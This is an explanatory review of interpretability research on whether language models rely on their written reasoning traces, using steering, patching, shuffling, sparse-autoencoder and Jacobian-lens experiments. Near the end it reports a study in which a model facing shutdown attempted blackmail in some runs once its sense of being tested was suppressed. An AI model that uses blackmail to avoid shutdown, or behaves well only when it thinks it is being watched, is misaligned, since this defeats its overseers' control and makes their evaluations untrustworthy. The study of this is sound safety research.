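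The reachability labels may contain errors. The paper gives 3, 10, 10, 50 and 450 as a dead end for a target of 425, but 450 − 50 ÷ (3 − 10 ÷ 10) equals 425. The mistake may be only in the illustration, and it would not affect the labels for final answers.

The team then steered the model along three kinds of direction: the probe's direction, the difference between average states in correct and incorrect traces, and an optimised vector. They optimised this vector by freezing the model and adjusting the vector until adding it made a correct final answer as likely as possible, given the trace already written. They varied the layers, components and tokens they steered, as well as the steering strength.

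None of the directions reliably helped. In tests on attention heads with 256 problems each, no setting corrected more than 5 answers. The difference in averages corrected 5 wrong answers and spoiled 4 correct ones, the optimised vector corrected 5 and spoiled 3, and the probe's direction, applied to all 22 heads, corrected 3 and spoiled 7. Steering more often mainly spoiled more answers. A gain of 5 percentage points would have meant about 13 more correct answers, so the tests could have detected a sizeable benefit but not a small one.

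Steering changed the length of traces and how often the model backtracked, so the failure wasn't simply due to weak interventions. A likelier explanation is that a signal of being on the right track doesn't contain the next step. The right step differs from problem to problem, but steering added the same vector every time. The model might still use the signal to decide when to backtrack, even if strengthening it can't supply a solution.

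Results from a larger model suggest the opposite. He et al. steered Llama-3.1-8B along directions learned by comparing right and wrong traces for the same question at similar stages. Accuracy rose from 79.3% to 84.6% on school maths, from 42.0% to 47.3% on MATH and from 74.6% to 76.0% on logic puzzles. Most of the effect came from steering early in the trace. However, the number of answers involved is small. The school maths percentages are consistent with 12 answers corrected and 4 made wrong out of 150, and the logic puzzle percentages are consistent with a net gain of one answer. The comparison also did not include steering along random directions as a control.

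The disagreement could come from differences in model size, task or the method used to find the directions. Nwadike and colleagues pooled traces from different problems, so their first two kinds of direction may partly encode how easy a problem is. If so, steering a model towards "easy" would not help it solve a hard problem. This can't explain why the optimised vector also failed. Learning directions within single ChainSearch problems and testing them against random directions would show how much the pooling matters.

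## How the answer draws on the reasoning tokens

Within a forward pass, information moves from one token to another only through attention. So if the content of a reasoning trace affects the answer, some attention heads must carry information from the trace as the model generates the answer. Researchers have looked for these heads and have altered the trace's text and hidden states to see whether the answer changes.

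### Heads that follow the trace

Zhang and colleagues at Microsoft could flip models' answers by changing the states of key reasoning tokens. Before doing so, they tested how much reasoning helped three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5, 7 and 8 billion parameters. For comparison, they replaced the reasoning trace with one sentence saying that the thinking was finished. On MATH-500, the distilled models were about 10 percentage points more accurate with their own traces than with this sentence, and the full DeepSeek-R1 was about 5 points more accurate.

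This is far less than the 52 to 82 points that models lost when He, Fan and colleagues erased the trace. The prompt may explain some of the difference, because it included an instruction to reason step by step. A model without a trace can still do that in its answer, which for these models is a written solution and not just a number.

The Microsoft team then used 100 problems per model to measure which tokens the models attended to while writing their answers. Averaged over all heads, earlier answer tokens received more attention than the trace, but the trace still received a substantial share. The question received relatively little.

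In each model, the ten heads that attended most to the trace were mainly in the middle layers, such as layers 8 to 16 of 32 in the Llama-based model. The team calls these reasoning-focus heads. Few of them were also induction heads, which continue a pattern that has appeared before, or retrieval heads, which copy facts out of a long text. Some heads in the earliest layers gave the trace a lot of total attention, but only because it is long. They spread their attention almost evenly over tokens such as punctuation marks and prepositions.

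In plots of single attention heads in the middle layers, attention begins at the start of the trace and moves forward through it as the model writes the answer. This path often ends near a word such as "wait" or "alternatively", where the model had finished a solution and begun to check it. Some plots contain several parallel paths, which seem to match alternative solutions.

These plots cover one head per model and a few problems each. A head would also follow the trace in this way if the model were simply summarising it. The pattern shows that the model rereads its reasoning, but the model could already have decided on the result by then.

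### Why high attention does not prove use

A head's output at one token is a weighted sum:

output = Σ *aᵢ* *vᵢ*, summed over the tokens *i* up to that point

Here *aᵢ* is the attention weight on token *i*, and *vᵢ* is what the head extracts from that token's hidden state. A large weight means little if *vᵢ* contains nothing relevant, or if later layers do not use the head's output. For example, the Microsoft team's models gave noticeable attention to the first token of the text while writing their answers. But that token comes before the question, and tokens cannot attend to later ones, so its hidden state is the same for every problem and contains no information about the one being solved.

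Attention can also suggest a wrong explanation. The team used a reasoning-focus head to trace an error by the smallest model, which had to simplify an expression to the form Ar² + Br + C. The correct result is 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model wrote in its trace that C is 0. As the model wrote this, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ is just 0 and can be ignored. The team infers that the model confused the vanished r³ term with the constant. However, the trace had already simplified the expression to 0r³ + 6r² − 4r, from which C = 0 follows. The model had therefore lost the constant earlier, and the head's attention did not point to that mistake.

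To test for influence, Zhang and colleagues patched hidden states between closely matched questions, such as whether 5 or 6 is the number of sides of a pentagon, and the same question about a hexagon. The model wrote a trace and an answer for each. The team padded the two texts to equal length and gave both traces a concluding phrase in the same format. They then copied one token's hidden state at one layer from one run into the other. To measure the effect, they used the gap between the logits of the two answers, which are the scores that a model converts into probabilities:

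shift = (gap after patching − gap before) / (gap in the other run − gap before)

A shift of 0 means the patch had no effect, and a shift of 1 means the model now favours the other answer as strongly as it did in the other run. In the team's detailed example, patching a single token in the trace gave a shift of up to about 0.5, roughly where the two answers become equally likely.

Patching the trace token worked in earlier layers but had little effect in later ones. Patching began to work on the last tokens before the answer at about the layers where its effect on the trace token faded. The middle layers therefore seem to carry the result from the trace to the position where the model writes its answer. The reasoning-focus heads are in roughly the same layers, but this match is the only evidence that they carry the result, because the team patched whole hidden states rather than individual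 heads.

The token with this effect was in the trace's concluding phrase, where the two traces gave different answers. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model can copy a result it has written down, such as the 19 at the end of the pens trace. It is much weaker evidence about the steps that led to the result.

### Moving trace states into a direct answer

Researchers can also patch between a run with reasoning and a run without it, in either direction. Copying trace states into a direct-answer run tests whether those states are enough to produce the right answer, while copying states from a run without reasoning into the trace tests whether the answer depends on the original trace states. The two tests can give different results. If a model can work out 19 from the pens question alone, it will still answer correctly after the trace is overwritten, even if the trace's states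 could have supplied the answer.

*When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* describes the most thorough attempt to move trace states into direct answers, using 1,319 school maths problems. Llama 3.1 8B solved 84.6% of them with a trace, but only 8.7% when told to give just the number. The researchers copied the hidden state of every trace token, at every second layer, into the end of the answer-only prompt. They copied one state at a time, making about 2,400 patches for a 150-token trace.

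For 99.5% of problems, at least one patch led to the correct answer. This included 205 of the 211 problems for which Llama's own trace had ended in a wrong answer. But with so many attempts per problem, a single success is easy to get. Individual patches worked 20 to 31% of the time, depending on the layer's depth. When the original trace was wrong, an average of 12.6% of patches worked.

The model often responded to a patch by ignoring the instruction and writing out new reasoning. The table shows how often Llama was then correct:

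| What the model wrote after the patch | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 62.5% |
| Equations only | 51.8% |
| One short step | 36.6% |
| The answer alone | 10.8% |

When the model gave only an answer, it did barely better with the patch than without it. Most successes came from reasoning that the model wrote after the patch, with the question still in its context.

The success rates for different tokens also suggest that the states did not carry a finished answer. If they had, patches from late in the trace and from the results of calculations should have worked best. Patches from the first quarter of the trace worked 33.6% of the time, compared with 22.0% for the last quarter, and patches from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for calculated results. There is some sign of a stored answer late in the trace, but the effect is small. Bare answers were right 15.3% of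 the time after patches from the last quarter and 9.1% after patches from the first.

In one problem, the model was asked how long 720 grams of food would last three cats. Its trace left out the number of cats and gave 6 days. After the state of the word "need" from that trace was patched in, the model wrote a new calculation that included all three cats and gave 2 days. The state may already have contained the right approach, as the paper's title suggests, or the model may have succeeded because it had another try. Having the model reason through the problem again without a patch, as many times as there were patches, would show how often repeated attempts succeed anyway.

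To test whether any disturbance would produce the correct answer, the experimenters took about 65,000 successful patches and replaced the states with random vectors of the same magnitude. The model still reached the correct answer in 20.7% of cases. Most of the random vectors failed, so the content of the state clearly matters. But about a fifth of the successes required no information from the trace, presumably because the disturbance was enough to make the model start reasoning.

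### Overwriting the trace

*Bypassing the Rationale* tests the opposite direction. The experimenters ran a model on a prompt with reasoning and on one without, and copied states from the second run into the trace positions of the first. They measured how much less likely the reference answer became:

drop = max(0, log P(answer | prompt with trace) − log P(answer | same prompt, patched))

They also calculated a control drop from their placebo patches outside the trace, averaged over several random draws, and combined the two drops into an index:

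index = max(0, trace drop − control drop) / (trace drop + control drop)

If patching the trace lowers the log-probability by 0.6 and patching elsewhere lowers it by 0.2, the index is 0.5. The index is 0 when the trace matters no more than other positions, and the experimenters also set it to 0 when both drops are tiny. They calculated it separately for each layer, and the table shows the averages over the layers.

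| Task | Prompts | Index |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, yes or no (StrategyQA), 11 models | 20 | 0.00 to 0.12, by model |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 10 questions, each with a true and a false answer | 0.00 to 0.01, by answer |
| School maths (GSM8K), DialoGPT-large | 20 | 0.00 to 0.87, by problem |

The TruthfulQA prompt "with reasoning" contained only the instruction to think step by step, followed by the answer. Because it included no reasoning trace, the index of nearly zero is not evidence about whether models use their reasoning, although the experimenters conclude that models often bypass it, especially on TruthfulQA.

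The maths prompts did contain worked solutions. DialoGPT-large, an older chatbot model, had an average index of 0.37 on them, compared with 0.01 on StrategyQA, although the index was zero on 5 of the 20 maths problems. The higher average fits the idea that a trace matters more when the answer takes several steps to calculate. But the solutions came with the dataset, so the test measured how the model read someone else's reasoning.

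On StrategyQA, Phi-4-mini-reasoning scored 0.082 and the much larger phi-4 scored 0.007. The experimenters attribute the difference to the smaller model's training in reasoning, but that explanation does not fit the other models well. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B can also write long reasoning traces, yet they scored 0.000 and 0.001. The highest score, 0.123, went to an ordinary instruction-tuned mixture-of-experts model.

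A low average across layers is also hard to interpret. If information from the trace has already reached the answer position by the middle layers, as the pentagon experiment suggests, then overwriting the trace in a later layer won't affect the answer. The experimenters acknowledge this. A model could therefore depend entirely on its trace and still have an index of zero in half its layers.

### Which heads carry the effect

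Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, patched individual attention heads in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They gave the model 32 simple maths word problems, once with a worked example that prompted reasoning and once with an example that gave only the answer. For each token of the reasoning trace, they copied each head's output, one head at a time, into the run without reasoning, right after the words "The answer is".

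No single head made much difference. The team then grouped the trace tokens by part of speech, chose the three heads that had worked best for each group, and patched them all at once, about 12 heads per problem. About 70% of these heads were in layers 8 to 15 of the model's 24. One head in layer 14 was chosen for 21 of the 32 problems. This agrees with the Microsoft study, which also found the middle layers important.

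The researchers measured the effect using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those from the run with reasoning. This divergence is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 0.693 when they have nothing in common. Patching the chosen heads reduced the average divergence from 0.387 to 0.242. When the researchers used the trace for a different problem both to choose the heads and to supply their outputs, the average divergence still fell to 0.259.

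About seven-eighths of the improvement did not depend on the trace being about the right problem. Dura and colleagues suggest that the heads carry partly reusable support for reasoning. The heads may also carry something simpler, such as the form the answer should take. A stricter measure is the correct answer's lead over the nearest competing answer. On that measure, same-problem patching recovered on average only 18% of the difference between the two runs, and random values recovered none.

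The random values show that the copied outputs matter, but they don't show that the choice of heads matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) patches heads in a different setting and adds a control for this, copying real activations through an equal number of heads outside the proposed circuit. It counts an effect only if it is larger than the effects in both this control and another that uses unrelated tokens in the source prompt.

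The team also removed the chosen heads by setting their outputs to zero. The table shows the model's accuracy:

| Heads removed | With reasoning | Direct answer | Bare equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.6% | 31.3% | 34.4% |
| Chosen by patching trace activations | 0.0% | 12.5% | 9.4% |
| Chosen by patching random values | 12.5% | 6.3% | 18.8% |
| Random | 37.5% | 15.6% | 34.4% |

Removing the chosen heads did the most damage when the model reasoned, but removing heads chosen by their response to random values did nearly as much. The difference between 0% and 12.5% is four of the 32 problems. The selection may therefore partly pick out heads that are sensitive to any disturbance. The chosen heads also mattered for bare equations such as 28 − 15, so they are not specific to reasoning traces.

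In the runs with reasoning, the team removed heads at every token the model wrote. Some of the resulting traces repeated the same multiplication without reaching an answer, and others mixed in details from the worked example, such as its six friends. This shows that the model needs these heads to write a trace. Keeping the trace fixed and removing the heads only while the model writes the answer would test whether it also needs them to read the trace.

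### Corrupting one step at a time

The steps of a trace need not matter equally. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* measures the effect of each step by corrupting it, for example by changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleting everything after it. The measure is based on the margin, which is the correct answer's logit minus the highest other logit, scaled to make models comparable:

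loss = 100 × (margin with intact trace − margin with corrupted trace) / |margin with intact trace|

A loss of 100 means the correct answer's lead has disappeared. On school maths, the average loss was about 96 for both Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, and 61 for Gemma 2 9B. On a bracket-matching task, it was below 13 for all three. On logical deduction, it was 84 for DeepSeek-Coder, 21 for Llama and −52 for Gemma.

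A negative loss means that corrupting the trace increased the correct answer's lead. Gemma answered 99% of the deduction questions correctly, and the experimenters conclude that it had already computed the answer and the reasoning only interfered. The negative loss might also come from the corruption itself, which could turn "every wumpus is a zumpus" into "no wumpus is a zumpus". A negative statement might push the model towards "false" regardless of the logic. Reporting the loss separately for questions with true and false answers would show whether this happened.

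The most damaging step came late, at the fifth or sixth step in maths, between the ninth and eleventh of 12 in bracket matching, and between the eleventh and sixteenth of 16 in deduction. The experimenters call this point the reasoning horizon and argue that later steps contribute little. For Llama and DeepSeek-Coder on deduction, however, the most damaging step was the last one, so there was no decline after it.

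Where the effect did decline, the experiment's design could also explain the decline. A trace corrupted near its end still contains all the correct earlier steps, and these may already state the answer. If the pens trace reaches "24 − 5 = 19" and then checks the result, corrupting the check does little harm because the 19 is still there. The experimenters acknowledge this and suggest replacing a step without deleting the rest. Even then, a small loss would show only that the model has the same information elsewhere.

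### Shuffling the words of a finished trace

Another way to find out what a model takes from a trace is to reorder its words. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* placed a rationale written by one model in the context of a second model (sometimes another copy of the first), which had to answer immediately. The experiments shuffled the rationale's sentences, all its words, or blocks of three consecutive words. With three-word blocks, "4 packs of 6 pens cost" would split into "4 packs of" and "6 pens cost", which could end up far apart.

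These are the results for one of the eight pairings of models, on multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and on difficult maths problems with open answers:

| Rationale | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Three-word blocks shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Intact | 84.2% | 72.3% |

Shuffling the sentences did almost no harm on either task. On MMLU-Pro, even shuffled words provided more than half of the benefit of the intact rationale, and keeping three-word blocks intact recovered about 63% of the difference between shuffled words and shuffled sentences. Word order mattered more in maths, where shuffled words provided about 41% of the benefit. Some pairings there needed five-word blocks to recover half of the difference, perhaps because an equation such as 24 − 5 = 19 counts as five words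 when written with spaces.

The experimenters ruled out several simple explanations. Wikipedia passages on the same topic and of similar length gave almost no benefit, so relevant vocabulary is not enough. Accuracy fell gradually as they deleted more of the rationale from the end, so the useful information was not all in a concluding sentence. When they shuffled the question instead of the rationale, the model needed much longer intact blocks, so models tolerate scrambled text less well in the question than in the rationale.

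They also used patching to find where short blocks help. They ran a model on the fully shuffled rationale and copied in the hidden states from the run with three-word blocks. Patching layers 4 to 12 recovered most of the difference in how strongly the model favoured the correct answer, and patching later layers recovered much less. The second and third words of each block contributed more than the first. This makes sense because attention only covers preceding text, and the first word of a block follows an unrelated word, while the other two follow words that belong with them.

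The results seem to conflict with those of He, Fan and colleagues, who found that shuffling a trace's tokens was as harmful as erasing it. A likely reason is that shuffling tokens can break up a number such as 450, while shuffling words leaves it intact.

The model seems to use a finished rationale mainly as a collection of short, self-contained pieces of information. "24 − 5 = 19" is just as useful before "4 × 6 = 24" as after it. Order may still have mattered when the model wrote the trace, because it could not have written "24 − 5" until it had worked out the 24, and writing that down may have made the next step possible. To test this, a researcher would have to disturb the early steps while the model is still writing and see whether it can complete the later ones.

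### States the model would not normally meet

Patching can create combinations of hidden states that never occur in ordinary use. The model may then respond to the unusual combination rather than to the information it contains. *Bypassing the Rationale* lists this as a limitation and notes that it may be worse in deep layers.

The problem is mildest in the pentagon experiment, where the copied state came from the same position in a concluding phrase with the same format. Even there, the patched state supported one answer while the rest of the trace supported the other. The cat-food experiment moved a state from the middle of a trace to the end of a prompt that forbade reasoning. Dura and colleagues combined outputs from about a dozen heads, taken from different words, into a single token that no real run would have produced.

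If overwriting a trace makes the answer worse, the foreign states may have caused the damage by themselves, which makes the trace look more important than it is. A patch that produces a correct answer can also mislead, even though damage rarely generates the right number. Random vectors led to correct answers in 20.7% of cases, which shows that a disturbance can help by changing what the model does next.

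A useful control must insert hidden states that are as foreign to the run as those in the patch being tested. The random positions in *Bypassing the Rationale* mostly fail to do this. The question comes first in both prompts, so its tokens have identical hidden states in both runs, and swapping them changes nothing. But patching the trace can insert states that the other run computed for the words "Final answer" and the answer itself. A better control would take states from a trace for a reworded version of the same problem. These would be just as foreign to the run but carry the same information as the states they replace, so any effect on the answer would have to come from the disturbance.

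Editing the text avoids part of the problem, because the model then computes all its own hidden states. But a shuffled rationale is also unlike what a model usually reads, so some of the drop from 84.2% to 69.6% may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the information lost with the word order.

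## Internal features common to reasoning and answering

A hidden state carries everything a model represents at one token, so patching a whole state can change an answer without showing which concept was responsible. Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to compare and remove individual features instead. If a model uses the same concepts when it answers directly and when it answers after reasoning, many of the same features should be active in both cases.

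### Comparing a direct answer with a reasoned one

Wang and colleagues tested this on five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, using SAEs trained by other teams. The questions came from three multiple-choice sets (LogiQA, OpenbookQA and ARC-Easy) and the school maths set GSM8K. Each model answered every question directly, then again with its own finished trace in the context. Both times, the team took the hidden state just before the model wrote its answer and passed it through the same SAE.

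Suppose an SAE has only five features, with these activations:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer (*a*) | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Answer after reasoning (*b*) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The team measured the overlap in three ways:

- cosine = Σ *aᵢbᵢ* / (√Σ*aᵢ*² × √Σ*bᵢ*²) = 7 / (√15 × √9) ≈ 0.60
- Jaccard = features active in both / features active in either = 2 / 5 = 0.40
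- recall = Σ *bᵢ* / Σ *aᵢ*, both summed over the features active in the direct answer = 3 / 7 ≈ 0.43

The cosine gives most weight to strong features. Here, feature 3 supplies 6 of the 7 in the numerator. The Jaccard score counts features regardless of strength. Recall is meant to show how much of the direct answer's activity reappears after reasoning, but it is not a true proportion because it can exceed 1. Doubling every activation in the second row would double recall to 0.86 without changing which features are active.

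For Llama 3.1 8B on LogiQA, the three averages were 0.91, 0.61 and 0.86. Overlap was lowest on GSM8K, where 33 to 50% of the features active in a direct answer were also active after reasoning, compared with 48 to 75% on the multiple-choice sets.

These scores compare two answers, and the trace is used only as context for the second. Wang and colleagues argue that by the time the model settles on an answer, its activations at that position represent the relevant concepts from the trace. That is plausible, but the comparison misses any feature that was active only while the model was reasoning.

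### Removing the shared features

To test whether the shared features influenced the answer, the team removed them from the hidden state in the direct-answer run and measured how much less likely the answer became:

*r*′ = *r* − Σ *aᵢdᵢ*, summed over the shared features

effect = P(answer | *r*) − P(answer | *r*′)

Here *r* is the hidden state and *dᵢ* is the SAE's direction for feature *i*. In the example, features 3 and 4 are shared, so the experimenters would subtract 3*d*₃ + *d*₄. If the answer's probability fell from 0.90 to 0.30, the effect would be 0.60.

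As controls, they removed random features that were active in only one of the two runs, including one set chosen to change the hidden state by about the same total amount. They also removed the strongest features of the direct answer, taking as many as there were shared ones. The table gives some of the average effects across layers:

| Model and task | Shared features | Strongest features | Random features active only in the direct answer |
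|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, ARC-Easy | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B, LogiQA | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B, GSM8K | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Easy | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Wang and colleagues describe the effect of removing random features as close to zero, but for Llama it was about half the effect of removing the shared ones, even though the control removed fewer features than it should have. On ARC-Easy, Llama had an average of 13.5 shared features and only 5.2 that were active in the direct answer alone, so the control could remove only about five.

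Removing the strongest features worked about as well as removing the shared ones. The team takes this as a sign of how much the shared features matter, since it did not select them for strength. A simpler explanation is that the two sets are largely the same. A feature that is strongly active in one run is more likely to be active in the other, so selecting shared features may mostly select strong ones. Comparing shared and unshared features of equal strength would show whether being shared matters independently of strength.

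The effects on GSM8K are small partly because they are measured as absolute drops in probability. If a model gives its direct answer a probability of 0.20, removing features cannot lower it by more than 0.20. In Qwen3-8B, removing the strongest features lowered the answer's probability by 0.19 without a reasoning trace and by 0.74 with one. Dividing each effect by the starting probability would make the tasks easier to compare.

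### Shared reasoning or the same output

Both hidden states come from just before the model writes its answer, and Wang and colleagues kept only the questions on which the two answers agreed. If the model is about to write "B" both times, features that prepare "B" should be active both times, however it reached that answer, and removing them would make "B" less likely. Features that encode only the upcoming output could therefore produce both the overlap and the causal effect. They could also explain why the shared features mattered about as much with the trace in context as without it (0.72 and 0.67 for Qwen3-8B on LogiQA).

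The team tried to rule this out by giving the model each answer letter on its own, recording which features became active, and excluding those features from the removal. The effect averaged 99.7% of its original size. But a model's state after reading "B" differs from its state when it is about to write "B", so this check probably missed the relevant features.

A second check excluded features shared on more than 90% of questions, in case they only reflected the multiple-choice format. Excluding them made no difference in the Qwen models. In Llama, it removed 70% of the effect on LogiQA, so much of what looked like shared reasoning there was probably generic. A feature that prepares the answer "B" would also pass this check, because it should be active on only about a quarter of the questions.

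A better control would pair the direct answer to one question with the reasoned answer to an unrelated question whose answer is the same letter. If removing the features common to that pair had just as large an effect, those features would have little to do with reasoning about either question.

One case study suggests that the shared features represent more than the output. On a LogiQA question about Chinese folk art, Gemma 2 9B's shared features in the early layers related to Chinese names and terms. Those in later layers related to exam-style text and logical observations, according to descriptions written by Gemini 3 Flash. Some features didn't correspond to any words in the trace. But the experimenters removed all of a layer's shared features together, so the example doesn't show which features influenced the answer.

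The effect also varies with depth. On the multiple-choice sets, it peaked between 70% and 97% of the way through the network in every model except Gemma 2 2B, where it peaked at the start. A late peak is consistent with features that prepare the output, although the peak usually came before the final layer. On GSM8K, four of the five models peaked in the first quarter of their layers. A model is very unlikely to have finished a multi-step calculation by then, so removing features there may simply disrupt its processing of the prompt.

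Qwen3-8B's effect was high in most layers, whereas Llama's could change by 0.3 from one layer to the next. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen's reasoning and answering are linked throughout the network and Llama's only at certain stages. But the two models' SAEs come from different teams, and Qwen's have 100 features active at a time while Llama's have about 18. Using a sparser SAE for the smaller Qwen model barely changed that model's average effect, so the number of active features probably doesn't fully explain the difference between Qwen and Llama.

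### Why overlap predicts so little

To see whether overlap could replace the causal test, the team split the questions for each model and task at the median overlap (cosine), and again at the median effect. By design, about 50% of all questions had an above-median effect. Among questions with above-median overlap, 54% did. The study reports this ratio, 54 / 50 = 1.08, as an 8% increase. Across the 20 combinations of model and task, the ratio ranged from 0.94 to 1.18.

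Some of this weakness is expected, because overlap counts every active feature, relevant or not. But in several cases the effects also varied little. For Qwen3-8B on ARC-Easy, the median effect was 1.00, so removing the shared features eliminated the answer's probability on at least half of the questions. For Llama on GSM8K, the median was 0.01. No measure could rank questions well when their effects are nearly all the same. The 8% is good evidence against using overlap to judge a particular trace, but overlap might predict more on questions whose effects vary more.

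### Moving reasoning features into a direct answer

In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) tested whether features from a run with reasoning prompts could improve a direct answer. Removing features would instead test whether an answer depends on them. The study used two Pythia models, with 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters, on GSM8K problems.

In the larger model, moving two features raised the log-probability of the correct answer by more than 2.5, making the answer about 12 times as likely. With more features, the gain settled at around 1.8. In the smaller model, the same procedure did not help and lowered the log-probability by up to 8. The paper concludes that reasoning prompts make a model's internal reasoning more faithful, but only if the model is large enough.

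The set-up does not support that conclusion. The reasoning prompt contained three worked examples followed by the problem, while the other prompt contained only the problem. By their description, Chen and colleagues took the hidden state from the second layer at the last token of the input, when the model had processed three examples of reasoning but generated none of its own. The features could just encode that a worked solution or a number comes next. A prompt with three examples that gave only the answers would have been a better comparison, because it would show the format without the reasoning.

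How they moved the features is also a problem, because they trained one SAE on the reasoning prompts and another on the plain prompts. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the two sets of activations hard to compare. Feature 17 in one SAE need not represent the same concept as feature 17 in the other, so copying its activation across could switch on an unrelated concept.

This could explain why, in the larger model, features chosen at random often raised the correct answer's log-probability more than the features that differed most between the two prompts (by 4.3 against 1.2 in one comparison). Chen and colleagues infer that useful information is spread across many features, but the result would be just as likely if it hardly mattered which features they moved.

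The models are a further weakness, because both were trained only on general text, without any training in reasoning or following instructions. Models this small would be expected to solve very few GSM8K problems. The study measures the probability of the correct answer, and a twelvefold increase might take it from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 800, so the model would still almost never give that answer. If it can't solve a problem even with a trace, its features have no successful reasoning to carry into the answer. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a threshold.

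The study also presents as evidence that features were easier to interpret under the reasoning prompt. GPT-3.5 described what each feature responds to, and the interpretability score is the correlation between the activations predicted from that description and the real ones. In the larger model, the average score was 0.056 with the reasoning prompt and −0.013 without it. The difference is statistically significant, but both scores are so close to zero that the descriptions explained almost nothing about either set of features.

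### Concepts a model can both state and use

For a concept to appear in a reasoning trace, the model must at some point represent it in a form that it can turn into words. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether the model also uses that form to work out answers (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to a hidden state would affect the model's later output. For small changes, the effect on the final layer is roughly linear, so a matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) can describe it. The team averaged this matrix over 1,000 prompts, and over the effects on the same token and all later ones:

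*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer, token *t*′) / ∂*h*(this layer, token *t*), for *t*′ ≥ *t*

Multiplying a hidden state by *J* and applying the model's normal output layer gives a score for every word in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring words are those the state tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging over many prompts filters out effects specific to one context. An older method, the logit lens, applies the output layer directly, without *J*, and works less well in the earlier layers.

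The lens also assigns each word a direction in the hidden state, which lets researchers exchange one concept for another. Most of the experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the model processed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the lens at middle layers, although it was in neither the prompt nor the answer. The team then measured how strongly the hidden state pointed along the "spider" and "ant" directions and swapped the two values, leaving the rest of the state unchanged. The model's answer changed from 8 to 6.

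On 50 prompts of this kind, the swap produced the matching answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The team also swapped the answers themselves, "8" for "6", to check whether the "ant" direction worked only because it already contained some trace of "6". The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier in the network than the answer swap, which suggests that the model identified the animal first and then used it to find the number.

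A common format should also work for different questions. The team replaced the model's internal representation of "France" with that of "China" on prompts about the country's capital, language and continent, and the model gave the Chinese answer each time. Across a wider set of countries, months, animals and number words, however, only 76 of 192 swaps worked, or 101 when the swaps were made twice as strong. Most failures occurred when the original concept was only weakly present in the lens.

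Number words did worst, which matters for maths traces. The model may represent small numbers in some other form, or the lens may not capture the form it uses. The lens can still show some arithmetic. When Opus 4.5 computed (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing any steps, 21, 42 and 49 rose to the top in that order through the layers.

Gurnee and colleagues then tested whether these directions affect the answer more than others that encode the same concept. For 90 two-step prompts, they found the direction of the hidden concept without using the lens, and split it into a part made up of lens directions and a remainder. The lens part accounted for about 10 to 15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the remainder. When they stopped the remainder from altering the lens part in later layers, swapping the remainder changed the answer only 6% of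 the time.

A model can do some tasks without relying on this format, even when the relevant concept is present in a form the model could state. After a passage in Spanish, replacing the concept "Spanish" with "French" changed the model's answer when it had to name the language or a famous author who wrote in it. But the model still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when given that task.

### When the model writes its reasoning down

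Most of these experiments test answers that the model gives directly. One experiment that included written reasoning removed the ten most active lens directions at every token across a range of layers. This reduced Sonnet 4.5's performance on GSM8K much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The team's explanation is that the model no longer needs to hold intermediate results internally once it has written them down.

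However, the design favours that outcome. The team left alone any word that the intact model was likely to write next, to avoid simply preventing the model from writing it. In the pens problem, a model that is about to write "24" in its trace therefore keeps its internal "24". A model that answers directly also needs 24 but is not about to write it, so the procedure may remove it. The result fits the idea that writing a trace reduces the need for internal storage, but it doesn't show by how much.

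In another test, Sonnet 4.5 played an assistant that reads emails showing that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model described the situation as a test in its traces 71% of the time and never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. After the team removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario", the model mentioned a test only 3% of the time and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs.

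A single internal change affected both what the model wrote and what it did. Removing the direction for "fictional" probably makes that word harder to write, which would explain some of the drop from 71% to 3%, but it would not explain the blackmail. It remains unclear whether the removal changed the model's action directly or through the trace. Giving the intact model the altered traces would help distinguish these two possibilities.

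Another experiment trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. The model's behaviour then improved in similar situations without an interruption, although the training had not covered that behaviour. Removing the directions for the newly added concepts from its hidden states largely reversed the improvement. This is some of the paper's best evidence for a common format, because training the model's statements also changed its actions, and that change depended on the same directions.

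### What the lens can miss or build in

Gurnee and colleagues call the lens approximate and incomplete. It assigns directions only to concepts that are single tokens in the vocabulary, and its output is mostly noise in the first third of the network. They can't tell whether those early layers hold nothing the model could state or whether the lens fails to detect what is there. They also caution that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass these representations, in which case the lens wouldn't reveal it.

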